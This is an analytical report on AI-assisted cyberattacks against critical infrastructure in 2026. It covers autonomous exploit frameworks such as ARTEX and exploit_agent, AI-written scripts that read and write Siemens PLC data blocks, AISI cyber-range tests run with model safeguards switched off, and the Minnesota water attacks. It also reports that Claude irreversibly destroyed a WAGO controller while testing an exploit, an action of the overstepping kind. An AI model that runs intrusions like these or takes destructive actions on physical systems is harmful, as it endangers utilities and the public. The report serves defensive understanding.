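Google also found stolen data on the server, so the operator had real victims, though the company didn't disclose how many. It is less clear whether exploit_agent stole the data. The same server held tools for searching compromised networks, breaking into accounts and installing malware, and a person could have used those by hand. Google acknowledged that some AI-generated exploits failed, and that autonomous tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers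 ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes this as giving up stealth for speed.

Otto's headline and the phrase "no human in the loop" in the headline of Riley (2026), *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, both suggest less human involvement than Lazzaroni, who called it "limited". Somebody set up the server, arranged access to the models and apparently preferred French sites. However, the software could go from a patch's release to an attempted attack without anyone directing each step, a process that used to take a specialist days or weeks.

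None of the reported targets was a utility or a hospital, but the method would work against their software too. Suppose a manufacturer releases a patch for a programmable logic controller (PLC) one day after a plant's half-yearly maintenance stop. The owner can't install the patch for six months, but anyone can download it and compare it with the old version. A PLC is harder to analyse than a website, but even a system that fails most of the time could make many attempts in those six months.

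### Stage 5 and the "era of autonomous attacks"

Google rates the threat from attackers' use of AI in stages, and in November its analysts declared that the threat had reached Stage 5. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, defines Stage 5 as AI models carrying out multiple stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Attack stages include getting in, collecting passwords, spreading through the network and stealing data.

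The definition doesn't require a new technique or a minimum level of success or damage. VAPOR PANDA's campaign easily meets it. exploit_agent, which studies a patch and then uses it to attack, seems to meet it too. PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian malware that queried a model for commands, would not, because the model did only one small job.

Earlier cases probably meet Google's threshold as well. In Monterrey, Claude explored the network and tried passwords while a person directed the campaign. The espionage that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is another candidate. If these cases count, attackers had crossed the threshold about a year before Google said so.

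Google published its November findings with the slogan "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Its statement added that attackers' frameworks analyze updates, find the flaw and build an attack "all without human involvement". Stage 5 includes a human operator, which is consistent with Google's statement if the statement describes one part of the work and the Stage 5 definition describes the whole campaign. In the cases behind Google's warning, a person had a purpose and used agents to pursue it, but people who hear only the slogan are likely to imagine software that chooses its own victims for its own reasons.

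The slogan has better support as a claim about how common such attacks have become. In February 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agentic abilities, and that it had seen no breakthrough by state groups. Mandiant likewise wrote in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

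Google's September report contained a much stronger case, from the second quarter of 2026. CyberInsider reports that a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and, in under six hours, used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal login details. By then Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that every threat actor was using AI in some way. He expected criminals to favour attacks that are "faster than we can respond to", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

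Google published its report on ARTEX and similar frameworks on 30 October, and Geller quotes the November report as saying hackers' use of AI had reached "a critical inflection point". The FBI's figures also suggest wide use. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. As with PentAGI, some of these panels must belong to honest testers. Still, going from "beginning to show interest" to a campaign against 200 organisations within nine months is a large change, even if part of it reflects investigators knowing better what to look for.

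*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack that the team investigated. Agents broke through a company's defences layer by layer, doing work that Unit 42 estimated would have taken people about two weeks. Part of the evidence for AI's role is the attacker's claim, during ransom negotiations, that he had used frontier models and agentic frameworks designed for attacks. He had reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 had also examined the intrusion itself and accepted his explanation.

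Talos expects future frameworks to steal data and start ransomware on their own. This matters more to hospitals, which depend on their office networks, than any progress in attacking industrial controllers.

Hultquist's comment on the November findings was more sober than the slogan. He said attackers mostly have no groundbreaking new methods and are exploiting "known, unfixed issues", only faster and against many more targets. This is consistent with the slogan, because a tool can carry out old methods autonomously.

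The FBI's description of ARTEX mostly supports him. The weaknesses that its agents used include weak administrator passwords, leaked login details and web services that didn't require a login. But the FBI also warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications once built for a single department. Security people know these kinds of mistakes well, but the particular mistake in one supplier's portal may not be "known" to anyone, and no manufacturer will ever issue a patch for it. Such a portal used to be fairly safe because no skilled attacker would spend a day on it, but agents remove that protection.

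Hultquist's remark is much less reassuring for a utility that has to leave known flaws open for months than for an organisation that fixes them within days, because the attackers he describes look for unfixed flaws.

### Whether to publish such tools

ARTEX reopened an old argument among security researchers about whether to publish tools that work as well for attacks as for testing. Supporters argue that the surest way for defenders to learn what an attacker's agent would find in their network is to run one first. CERT-EU, which protects the computers of the EU's institutions, reported in April 2026 that AI tools were finding and exploiting flaws faster than organisations could patch them. It responded by building its own AI-powered penetration-testing system and recommended that others adopt AI security testing responsibly. Fabian (2026), who leads Google's red teams, writes in *The evolving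 role of the red team* that AI equips both attackers and defenders, and he regards the change as an opportunity for testers.

Most organisations can't build their own systems as CERT-EU and Google can, so free tools matter more to the testers who work for schools, clinics and town councils. Open code also lets defenders study how a framework behaves and learn to recognise it. If only governments and large firms had these tools, smaller organisations would still face attacks but couldn't use the tools to practise defending against them.

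A testing tool, however, only finds flaws, and the owner still has to fix them. A software company that discovers twenty flaws can fix them in a month, so it benefits from a free tool. A water utility may already know of twenty flaws that it can't fix before the next maintenance stop. Finding five more does little for its safety, while an attacker needs only one. In much of critical infrastructure, owners find flaws faster than they can fix them, so a public framework helps attackers more than owners.

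Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Talos concluded that its open publication, and the copies that then spread, almost certainly made this easier. According to the FBI, the framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but VAPOR PANDA's campaign began nine days later. Modified copies, archived versions and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, remain in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way into its user's own system. The withdrawal therefore particularly hurt honest users, who lost the official source and must either give up the tool or trust a stranger's copy, while criminals who don't mind the risk can keep using it.

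This supports the view that only law-abiding people obey restrictions, but the evidence concerns a tool that had already been public for ten weeks and had well over a thousand GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. It doesn't show that restricting ARTEX from the start would have been useless. If Autumn-27 had given it only to testers he had checked, a copy might still have leaked, but probably later and to fewer people.

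A better argument for publishing is that attackers can build frameworks themselves. The criminal behind the six-hour operation used a chatbot and some written instructions in the spring, before ARTEX existed. If nobody published these tools, a capable group would lose perhaps a few weeks, but people who could never have assembled a framework would lose much more. A published framework also gives them the harness that, in Joyce's view, lets a weaker model find vulnerabilities.

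Developers should therefore treat publication as permanent when deciding whether to release a tool. The case for publishing is strong for tools that find a flaw, report it and stop. It is much weaker for a framework that can run an entire intrusion unattended, because a tester who has the owner's permission can approve the risky steps one at a time. A developer could build in such approvals, but if the code is open, an attacker could remove them, though that too requires some skill.

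### Defending against attacks at machine speed

The FBI aimed its warning mainly at organisations with internet-facing applications, customer portals, cloud systems or supplier connections. In the invented town, the warning applies to the controls firm as much as to the utility. The firm holds the password to the pumps, and its forgotten portal is the sort of system ARTEX is good at finding.

In October, Google and Mandiant responded to what they called machine-speed intrusions with a report that included guidance on repair and prevention. In November Hultquist argued that defenders can't keep up by manual effort and "will have to embrace agentic defense", meaning AI agents that find flaws, patch them and respond to intruders. Google sells a product for this, but the advice has some independent support. Talos also warns that people may be unable to assess an attack and react before the attacking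 agents finish. It emphasises cutting off affected machines quickly and having a response plan that the organisation has already practised.

In an office, software can isolate computers on its own. If it isolates the bookkeeper's computer by mistake, the bookkeeper loses an hour. At a pumping station, the same mistake could leave operators unable to see the water level, and a defensive agent that scans the control network could knock out delicate equipment, as an attacker's agent might. A utility can let software act on its own in the office and at its boundary with the controls, and leave decisions about the controls to people who know the plant. Three hours is not long enough to find out who has the authority to cut the contractor's remote connection at night, so the utility can also decide that in advance.

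## AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers

Some controllers are directly reachable from the internet, so an attacker can get to a pump without going through the bookkeeper, the office network or the contractor. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were looking for such controllers made by Siemens and using AI to write the scripts that communicate with them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the warning as *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A).

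This warning is the closest of any that August to the one credited to Google, since it involves AI, legitimate-looking tools, factories and energy. The agencies' list of the most targeted sectors includes critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities, but not hospitals.

### What the controllers do and how attackers reach them

The S7 series is Siemens' family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program, and sets its outputs, such as motors and valves. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* lists assembly lines, water treatment, power grids, traffic lights and lifts among the things PLCs run. The attackers targeted models ranging from the old S7-200 to the current S7-1500, including the S7-1500's safety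 versions, which bring a machine to a safe stop when something goes wrong.

Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. The program stores the values it uses in areas of memory called data blocks. If the invented town had an S7 controller, one data block would hold the current water level and the two levels at which the pump starts and stops. Anyone able to read that block could monitor the tank, and write access would let them change when the pump starts.

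Pump controllers don't need to be on the open internet, but connecting one through a modem lets an engineer check readings from home instead of driving to the site. The agencies warn that owners who leave maintenance to outside firms may not realise that their controllers are exposed. Several companies scan the whole internet and keep searchable records of the devices they find, mostly for security research, and the attackers look up controllers in those records. *Active Threat Targeting Siemens S7 Series Programmable Logic Controllers*, an analysis of the advisory by the engineering consultancy 1898 & Co., points out that the attackers therefore don't scan for targets themselves, so an owner would see no sign of the search.

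Once the attackers find a controller, they rely largely on legitimate software to communicate with it. Plants have many ordinary reasons to connect programs to their PLCs, such as showing a tank level on a screen or filling in a daily report. Programmers have published free libraries for communicating with Siemens controllers, and the attackers built their scripts on one of them. SecurityWeek notes that such tools let the attackers tamper with a controller's memory, configuration data and ladder logic.

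A controller with no password can't distinguish an attacker's request from the plant's own, so the attacker needs no exploit. A script built on the library also looks much like the monitoring programs that engineers use. A security team can ban Cobalt Strike from its network and treat any copy as a sign of an attack, but it can't do that with a library that the plant's own reports depend on.

### What the agencies saw and what they feared

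The agencies say the attackers are already doing reconnaissance and developing their capabilities. They look for exposed controllers that run outdated software or have weak protection or none, and they test their scripts against particular controller models and quickly rewrite them with AI. The agencies also report that the attackers got into exposed devices whose logins still had default or minimal settings, and read from and wrote to data blocks.

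Writing to the controllers is the most worrying item on the list and the least clear. A write could change the level at which a pump starts, or it could put back the existing number to test whether the controller accepts it. The agencies say the reads and writes were "potentially" for reconnaissance, testing or preparing a later attack, and a page later they mention "future write operations" that would cause disruption. These passages suggest that the attackers have tried writing but haven't yet used it to disrupt anything. The agencies don't say how many controllers the attackers wrote to.

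A data block contains numbers, but their names are often kept in the engineer's project file on another computer, so an attacker who reads the block once may not know what the numbers mean. A value of 4.0 could be metres of water, bars of pressure or a setting no longer in use. An attacker who reads the block every few minutes for a month can work out more. For example, a number that rises overnight and falls at breakfast time is probably a tank level. This may be why the agencies call the reconnaissance persistent. A language model could help interpret the readings, although the agencies don't report that anyone has used one this way.

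The agencies infer from the pattern of activity that the attackers are "likely" preparing to cause operational effects against critical infrastructure. However, someone collecting access to sell would behave in much the same way for the first few months.

The agencies say unauthorised access could lead to halted production, damaged equipment, stolen process recipes, knock-on failures at other sites, and injuries if someone tampers with safety interlocks or emergency shutdowns. They report no case in which this campaign stopped a process or hurt anyone. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

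The agencies did not name the attackers either, and Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, calls them unidentified. Smart Industry wrote in its headline that cybercriminals had used AI-generated code "to crack" the controllers. That goes beyond the advisory, in which the agencies did not say whether criminals or a state were responsible and did not confirm any specific break-in.

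The agencies also gave no grounds for calling the scripts AI-generated. They published no script, named no model and mentioned no account logs. Their detection advice includes looking for connections timed more like automated scripts than human operators, but people have automated such connections for decades without AI. The agencies may have captured scripts with the kind of educational comments that Google found in its zero-day exploit, or an AI company may have shared the attackers' conversations with them. The NSA may also have intelligence that it will never publish. Outsiders can't verify from the published material that AI wrote the scripts.

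The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed for working attack scripts. They offer no measurement of this, but it is plausible for scripts of this kind. Siemens controllers are widely documented, the library is public, and writing a short program around a public library is among the things language models do best. A competent programmer could have written a basic version in an afternoon without AI, so AI makes the biggest difference to people who couldn't have written one at all or would have given up after a few errors.

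1898 & Co. notes that the agencies name no new vulnerability. The agencies are describing a change in what attackers can do, and the weaknesses are old. Frank Balonis of the security vendor Kiteworks similarly told Smart Industry that the underlying failure is rarely the PLC itself.

### The recommended protections

The agencies first ask owners to list every S7 controller they have, along with its software version and every computer that can program it. Owners can't disconnect equipment they don't know about, such as a modem an engineer fitted years ago. The agencies also ask owners to pass the advisory on to the outside firms that maintain their systems, since those firms may be the only ones who know how a controller is connected.

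The most useful step is to take the controllers off the internet and block the port that S7 controllers use for these connections at the firewall. The controllers then drop out of the scanning companies' records, and even a well-written AI script can't connect to them from abroad. The pump can usually keep running while somebody changes the firewall. For data that has to leave the plant, such as the readings in a daily report, the agencies suggest one-way gateways where appropriate. These let data out but not in, so an intruder on the office network can see the tank level but can't send a command.

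Next, owners can set an S7 controller's protection level to require a password for writing but not for reading. The control-room screen keeps working, but a stranger's script can no longer change the level at which the pump starts. The agencies also want owners to accept connections only from approved engineering computers and to require a second proof of identity for all remote access, which helps when an attacker has stolen the contractor's password.

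Patches matter because the attackers are also developing exploits for known flaws. But a patch doesn't protect a controller that has no password, because accepting the script's request isn't a flaw in the software. The agencies advise testing every update on a separate system before installing it, which is sensible for a chemical plant but nearly impossible for a utility with six employees and no spare controller. They also advise owners to start with the controllers that face the internet or sit in the buffer zone between the office and the plant.

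Owners can also switch off functions they don't use, such as the web server built into many controllers, to give attackers fewer ways in.

If an attacker gets through anyway, operators may still be able to spot the disguise. A genuine monitoring program normally runs on a known computer, reads more than it writes, and changes nothing outside maintenance hours. The agencies recommend recording normal activity and raising an alarm about anything else, such as a write at three in the morning with no work order. They also recommend checking the ladder logic for changes, because an attacker who has altered the program may leave all the on-screen readings looking normal. These measures need specialised monitoring software and somebody to read its alerts, so a town that has neither gets more for its money from the firewall and the password.

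### Claude and the WAGO controller

The scripts in the advisory use a controller's ordinary functions. Running one's own code on a controller is much harder, but it gives an attacker control that ordinary requests don't, including ways to move deeper into a plant and interfere with safety logic. Forescout, a security firm, tested whether Claude could help run such code. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) brought the test to wider notice on 1 September, two weeks after the agencies' warning.

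Forescout's research team, Vedere Labs, used controllers made by WAGO, a German manufacturer, so the results don't apply directly to Siemens. The researchers had a working exploit for one WAGO model, based on a flaw known since 2021, and wanted to adapt it to a similar model. They gave Claude the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's software, analysis tools, and a live connection to the device. Claude could run the tools, write and test code, and ask a researcher for help.

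Claude crashed the second controller fairly early, after one session had produced an invalid exploit. Getting the controller to run chosen code took far longer. Claude spent much of the time on wrong ideas and unrelated parts of the software, and several sessions reached their text limit before it found the cause. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, and pointed it to the part of the software where the flaw takes effect. They then worked through the code with Claude until it identified why the old exploit failed on the new controller model.

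The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. After that breakthrough, Claude produced two working demonstrations in only 12 minutes, each of which made the controller send a harmless message across the network.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the demonstrations into a program for controlling the device remotely. While testing a version of the program, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

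Forescout accepts that the same researcher could probably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and would still have had a working controller. The admission carries weight because the company sells protection for industrial equipment. But it is one firm's impression of one exploit on one target. Measuring how much Claude added would require a second researcher to attempt the same task without it, and nobody did that. The $535.74 also excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' pay.

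Claude started with a known flaw and an existing exploit for a closely related device, and experts were on hand to correct it. An attacker with all three is already dangerous. But the models tested were not the strongest available at the time, and stronger ones exist now. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, while its Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. A model that needs fewer corrections would quickly change Forescout's comparison, because the corrections took most of the effort.

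An attacker who wants to stop a pump can succeed by disabling its controller, but a spy who does so loses his access and alerts the owner. The stoppage is also harder to undo than one caused by changing a number, which an operator can fix by typing the old number back in. Forescout thinks an authorised agent making a mistake on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack one. The risk of mistakes applies directly to the defensive agents that Google and others recommend.

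Attackers also have little reason to take this route while so many controllers have no password. Forescout notes that they can still affect industrial equipment in many ways by easier means. For now, AI helps most with attacks that already required little skill. Difficult attacks are getting easier, but nobody has yet reported an attacker using AI to do what Claude did on the WAGO controller.

### Planning an attack on paper

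In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported a much larger test by Frenos, another security company. Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, less often than the best foreign model with freely downloadable weights, at 36.2%. The best American model of that kind reached 5.2%. These differences would be strange if the test measured only ability. Some models may have refused to help, or the fairly simple software that guided them may have suited some better than others. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody outside the company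 can check.

The models also only had to write plans. They were given the information about the target that real attackers have to gather, and the plans weren't run on any equipment. A model could plan correctly and still not know about undocumented wiring, such as the invented town's float switch. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often such a plan would work, but good evidence that some models understand how industrial systems fit together, the specialist knowledge that Google's Hultquist said attackers used to lack.

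### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built by experts for practising attacks. A model gets a starting point and a goal and has to work out the steps itself. The first range that a model completed, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.

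One of the ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no model had passed it until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten tries. The same version completed The Last Ones in six of ten. The Cooling Tower result is the institute's published result most relevant to factories and power grids, and it shows that a model can complete a simulated industrial attack without help. But AISI has written that its ranges at that stage lacked active defenders and defensive software, and did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

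On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for general business, administration and research. Despite its name, it has no power plant. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find.

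The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all of them. Even so, the difference between failing every run and succeeding in every run is far too large to be luck.

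Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research during their runs, forming ideas about how the hardened services worked, testing them, and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

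The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. A mistake in the network setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI notes that the models could do better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide, and it didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

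The lack of defenders makes the range much less realistic for a bank, where a security team on duty around the clock has a good chance of noticing something in fifteen hours and may cut off the intruder well before the attack ends. At the invented town's utility, nobody watches the network at night, so the lack of defenders and the late patches are both fairly realistic. AISI also concedes that most organisations now rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacks, but the networks that run pumps and turbines are much more likely to be entirely on site.

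The result is relevant to the Monterrey case, where a login page kept Claude out of the industrial side. A model that can research an unfamiliar service and find a new way in might have got past the password. Utilities have relied on a well-defended boundary to protect controllers they can't patch, and a boundary that stopped last winter's models may not stop these. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) similarly says that the progress of these models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations.

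### What a plant has that a test range lacks

Zero Energy ended when a model obtained the means to control the research computers. In a real attack on a water utility, getting that far would complete only the first of Assante and Lee's two stages.

On a range, software can also check whether the model has reached its goal of administrative control. In a plant, an attacker may change a number without knowing whether he has emptied a tank, set off an alarm or altered a setting for a pump that the utility removed years ago. He also has to wait for the physical process to respond, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait.

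Testers can reset a range after a failed attempt, which Forescout couldn't do with its WAGO controller. An attacker's agent that experiments in a plant as freely as agents do in ranges may alert the plant's operators, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack might disrupt the plant. A precise effect is therefore harder to achieve in a plant than in a range, although a plant is an easier target for an attacker who would accept any kind of damage.

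Some exercises come closer to the conditions in a real plant. For the sixteenth Locked Shields, an annual exercise held by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the SANS Institute, a training body, supplied a working power generation system with real industrial controls. Computer Weekly reports that 16 teams had to protect it during a live attack. Testing an AI attacker on equipment like that would be a much better test of the danger to infrastructure than using another office network, especially if operators were allowed to run the equipment by hand.

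## The July 2026 attacks on water systems and a British power plant

On the morning of Monday 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline to look for the cause, and the city asked residents to use less water while it drew on a local tank. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

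Attackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. They struck more than 30 water systems in the state that Sunday and Monday, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026).

### What the attackers changed

The FBI and EPA described the method three days later in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Attackers had reached two models of Rockwell Automation PLC, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the agencies didn't connect their notice to Minnesota, and that Minnesota hadn't said which controllers its attackers reached. The timing and effects match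 so closely that the attacks were probably part of the same campaign.

Once an attacker has changed a controller's network address, the control-room screen can't connect to it because it is still using the old address, and the new password keeps the utility's engineers from changing the address back. The controller may keep running its program the whole time. According to the FBI and EPA, whether anything physical stopped depended on the controller's model, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

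Utilities reported both loss of pressure and flooding. The agencies didn't explain how the same change could cause both, but a broken connection between two controllers might lead to either. For example, a PLC at a tank may send the water level to another PLC at the pump. If the readings stop arriving, the pump may stay off until the pipes lose pressure or stay on until the tank overflows, depending on how an engineer programmed it.

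In the invented town, an operator got up the hill in time because a low-level alarm went off. The July attackers may have cut off similar alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the affected controllers in one city tracked equipment alarms along with water level, pressure and pump operations.

Low pressure can also let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell people to boil their water even if nobody has tampered with the treatment chemicals. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed overnight.

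At least one organisation noticed differences in its controllers' ladder logic at several sites and found that somebody had modified the project files. This is more worrying than a changed address because making a useful change to a controller's program takes some understanding of the plant, while anyone with access can change the address. It also complicates recovery, because a utility that regains access may restart its pumps using the attacker's program. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks program changes. The agencies advise using it, but only after checking the program, since the switch would also preserve any changes an attacker had made.

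Most places recovered quickly. Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, lost communication with its water equipment and restored it by Tuesday afternoon. Crews kept the system running in the meantime, with no effect on water levels or quality. Maple Plain declared a short state of emergency. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to Casey (2026). Recovery took longer elsewhere, with CISA (2026) reporting "sustained manual operations" and referring owners to Rockwell's instructions for regaining access to a controller when nobody knows the password.

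### How many systems

CISA gave the first national figure on 21 August. It had observed malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem (quoted in Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the targets were in at least 12 states. Its headline counts utilities instead of systems, but one utility can have several exposed controllers. The figure may also include systems that attackers targeted but did not get into. Because it covers the whole month, some of the activity may predate the weekend of the Minnesota attacks.

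Minnesota and CISA counted different things. Minnesota's IT agency called a water system impacted if investigators had confirmed malicious activity involving its technology, whether or not water service was interrupted. The state's 30-odd systems therefore cannot be treated as a third of CISA's hundred, although many news reports put the two numbers side by side.

The campaign was large, even on the most cautious reading. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall attacks affecting operations at so many targets at once, and that he knew of victims outside the water sector. The damage at each site was small, and nobody has reported contaminated water or injuries.

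The modems help explain how attackers reached so many places in two days. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. CISA warned that operators and outside firms had installed modems that might not be in any inventory, so even a well-run utility could have one without knowing it. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims. If a contractor connects many towns in the same way, an attacker who gets into one town's network knows how to get into the others.

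### What officials said about Iran

The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* (2026), federal agencies warned in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting PLCs in US infrastructure, and updated the warning on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks began.

US officials soon concluded that Iran was probably responsible, but *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (Volz and Londoño, 2026) reports that this assessment was preliminary and could change with more technical data. The officials also said someone might have been posing as Iranian to increase tensions, though former intelligence officials thought this unlikely. The FBI did not publicly name a culprit, and Minnesota hadn't established whether the same people were behind every incident.

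Other evidence comes from leaks and unnamed sources. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) appeared when there was still no official confirmation, and an anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, advised treating the attacks as Iranian "until proven otherwise". That is a sensible rule for a utility deciding which warnings to read first, but a government would need stronger evidence before retaliating.

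By 12 August, neither Iran nor its well-known hacktivist groups had claimed the attacks. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *A policy response to cyberattacks against key US infrastructure* later stated that a group closely tied to Iran had claimed them. A claim would be weak evidence of responsibility, because the group that experts mention most often has a record of taking credit for attacks it didn't carry out.

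### CyberAv3ngers

That group is CyberAv3ngers. The security firm Tenable found that the July attacks fit its pattern but did not blame it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026). The group presents itself as activists, while the US government calls it a front for the IRGC's cyber command. It has claimed attacks in Israel since 2020, and CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) notes that several of its claims about Israeli infrastructure were false.

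Its first well-known American attacks came in November 2023. The group searched online for Israeli-made Unitronics Vision controllers and logged in with the default password shared by every unit. At a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which regulated water pressure for two small townships, the screen then displayed an anti-Israel message. Levy (2024) reports that the local water authority had never had outside help with cybersecurity. Other victims included a brewery and an aquatics centre, which suggests that the group attacked whatever its search found. The US government says the campaign compromised at least 75 devices. Nobody has offered evidence that AI played a part, and it would probably have added little to an attack that relied on an online search and a default password.

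The group is also capable of more technically demanding attacks. VPN Central's *Iran-linked CyberAv3ngers targets water utilities and industrial controllers across the US* reports that researchers at the security firm Claroty linked it to IOCONTROL, custom malware for cameras, routers, fuel-management systems and controllers from many manufacturers. The malware disguises its messages as the devices' normal traffic.

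The intruders who attacked US controllers in 2026 used legitimate engineering software rather than exploits, and tampered with displays and project files, according to *CyberAv3ngers Reprised* (2026) by the security vendor Securonix. Engineers need that software to maintain the plant, so the attackers were turning a legitimate tool against infrastructure, though it was an ordinary maintenance program rather than an AI framework. Securonix sees extensive overlap with CyberAv3ngers' earlier methods, but notes that the US agencies did not name the group in their 2026 advisory.

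Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, named the group as CyberAv3ngers on 30 November. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a sustained campaign against internet-exposed control systems at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK. Unit 42 found that the group had moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

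A defaced screen alerts the operator, who will check the pump. If the attackers in the invented town had instead lowered the level at which the alarm sounds, the screen would look normal and the first warning might be a call from a resident with no water. Unit 42's finding suggests that exposed controllers make such changes easier than Assante and Lee expected in 2015, at least for single settings.

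### The British generator

On 22 August The Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had closed a British power plant for four days in July. The newspaper believed it was the first time they had "succeeded in closing down such a facility in the UK" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*).

The British government confirmed much less. In a statement carried in The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026), the energy department described "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk. It did not mention Iran or a four-day shutdown. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* also reports that the government had confirmed the incident without formally attributing it to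 anyone. Officials briefed the heads of energy companies two days after the story broke, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

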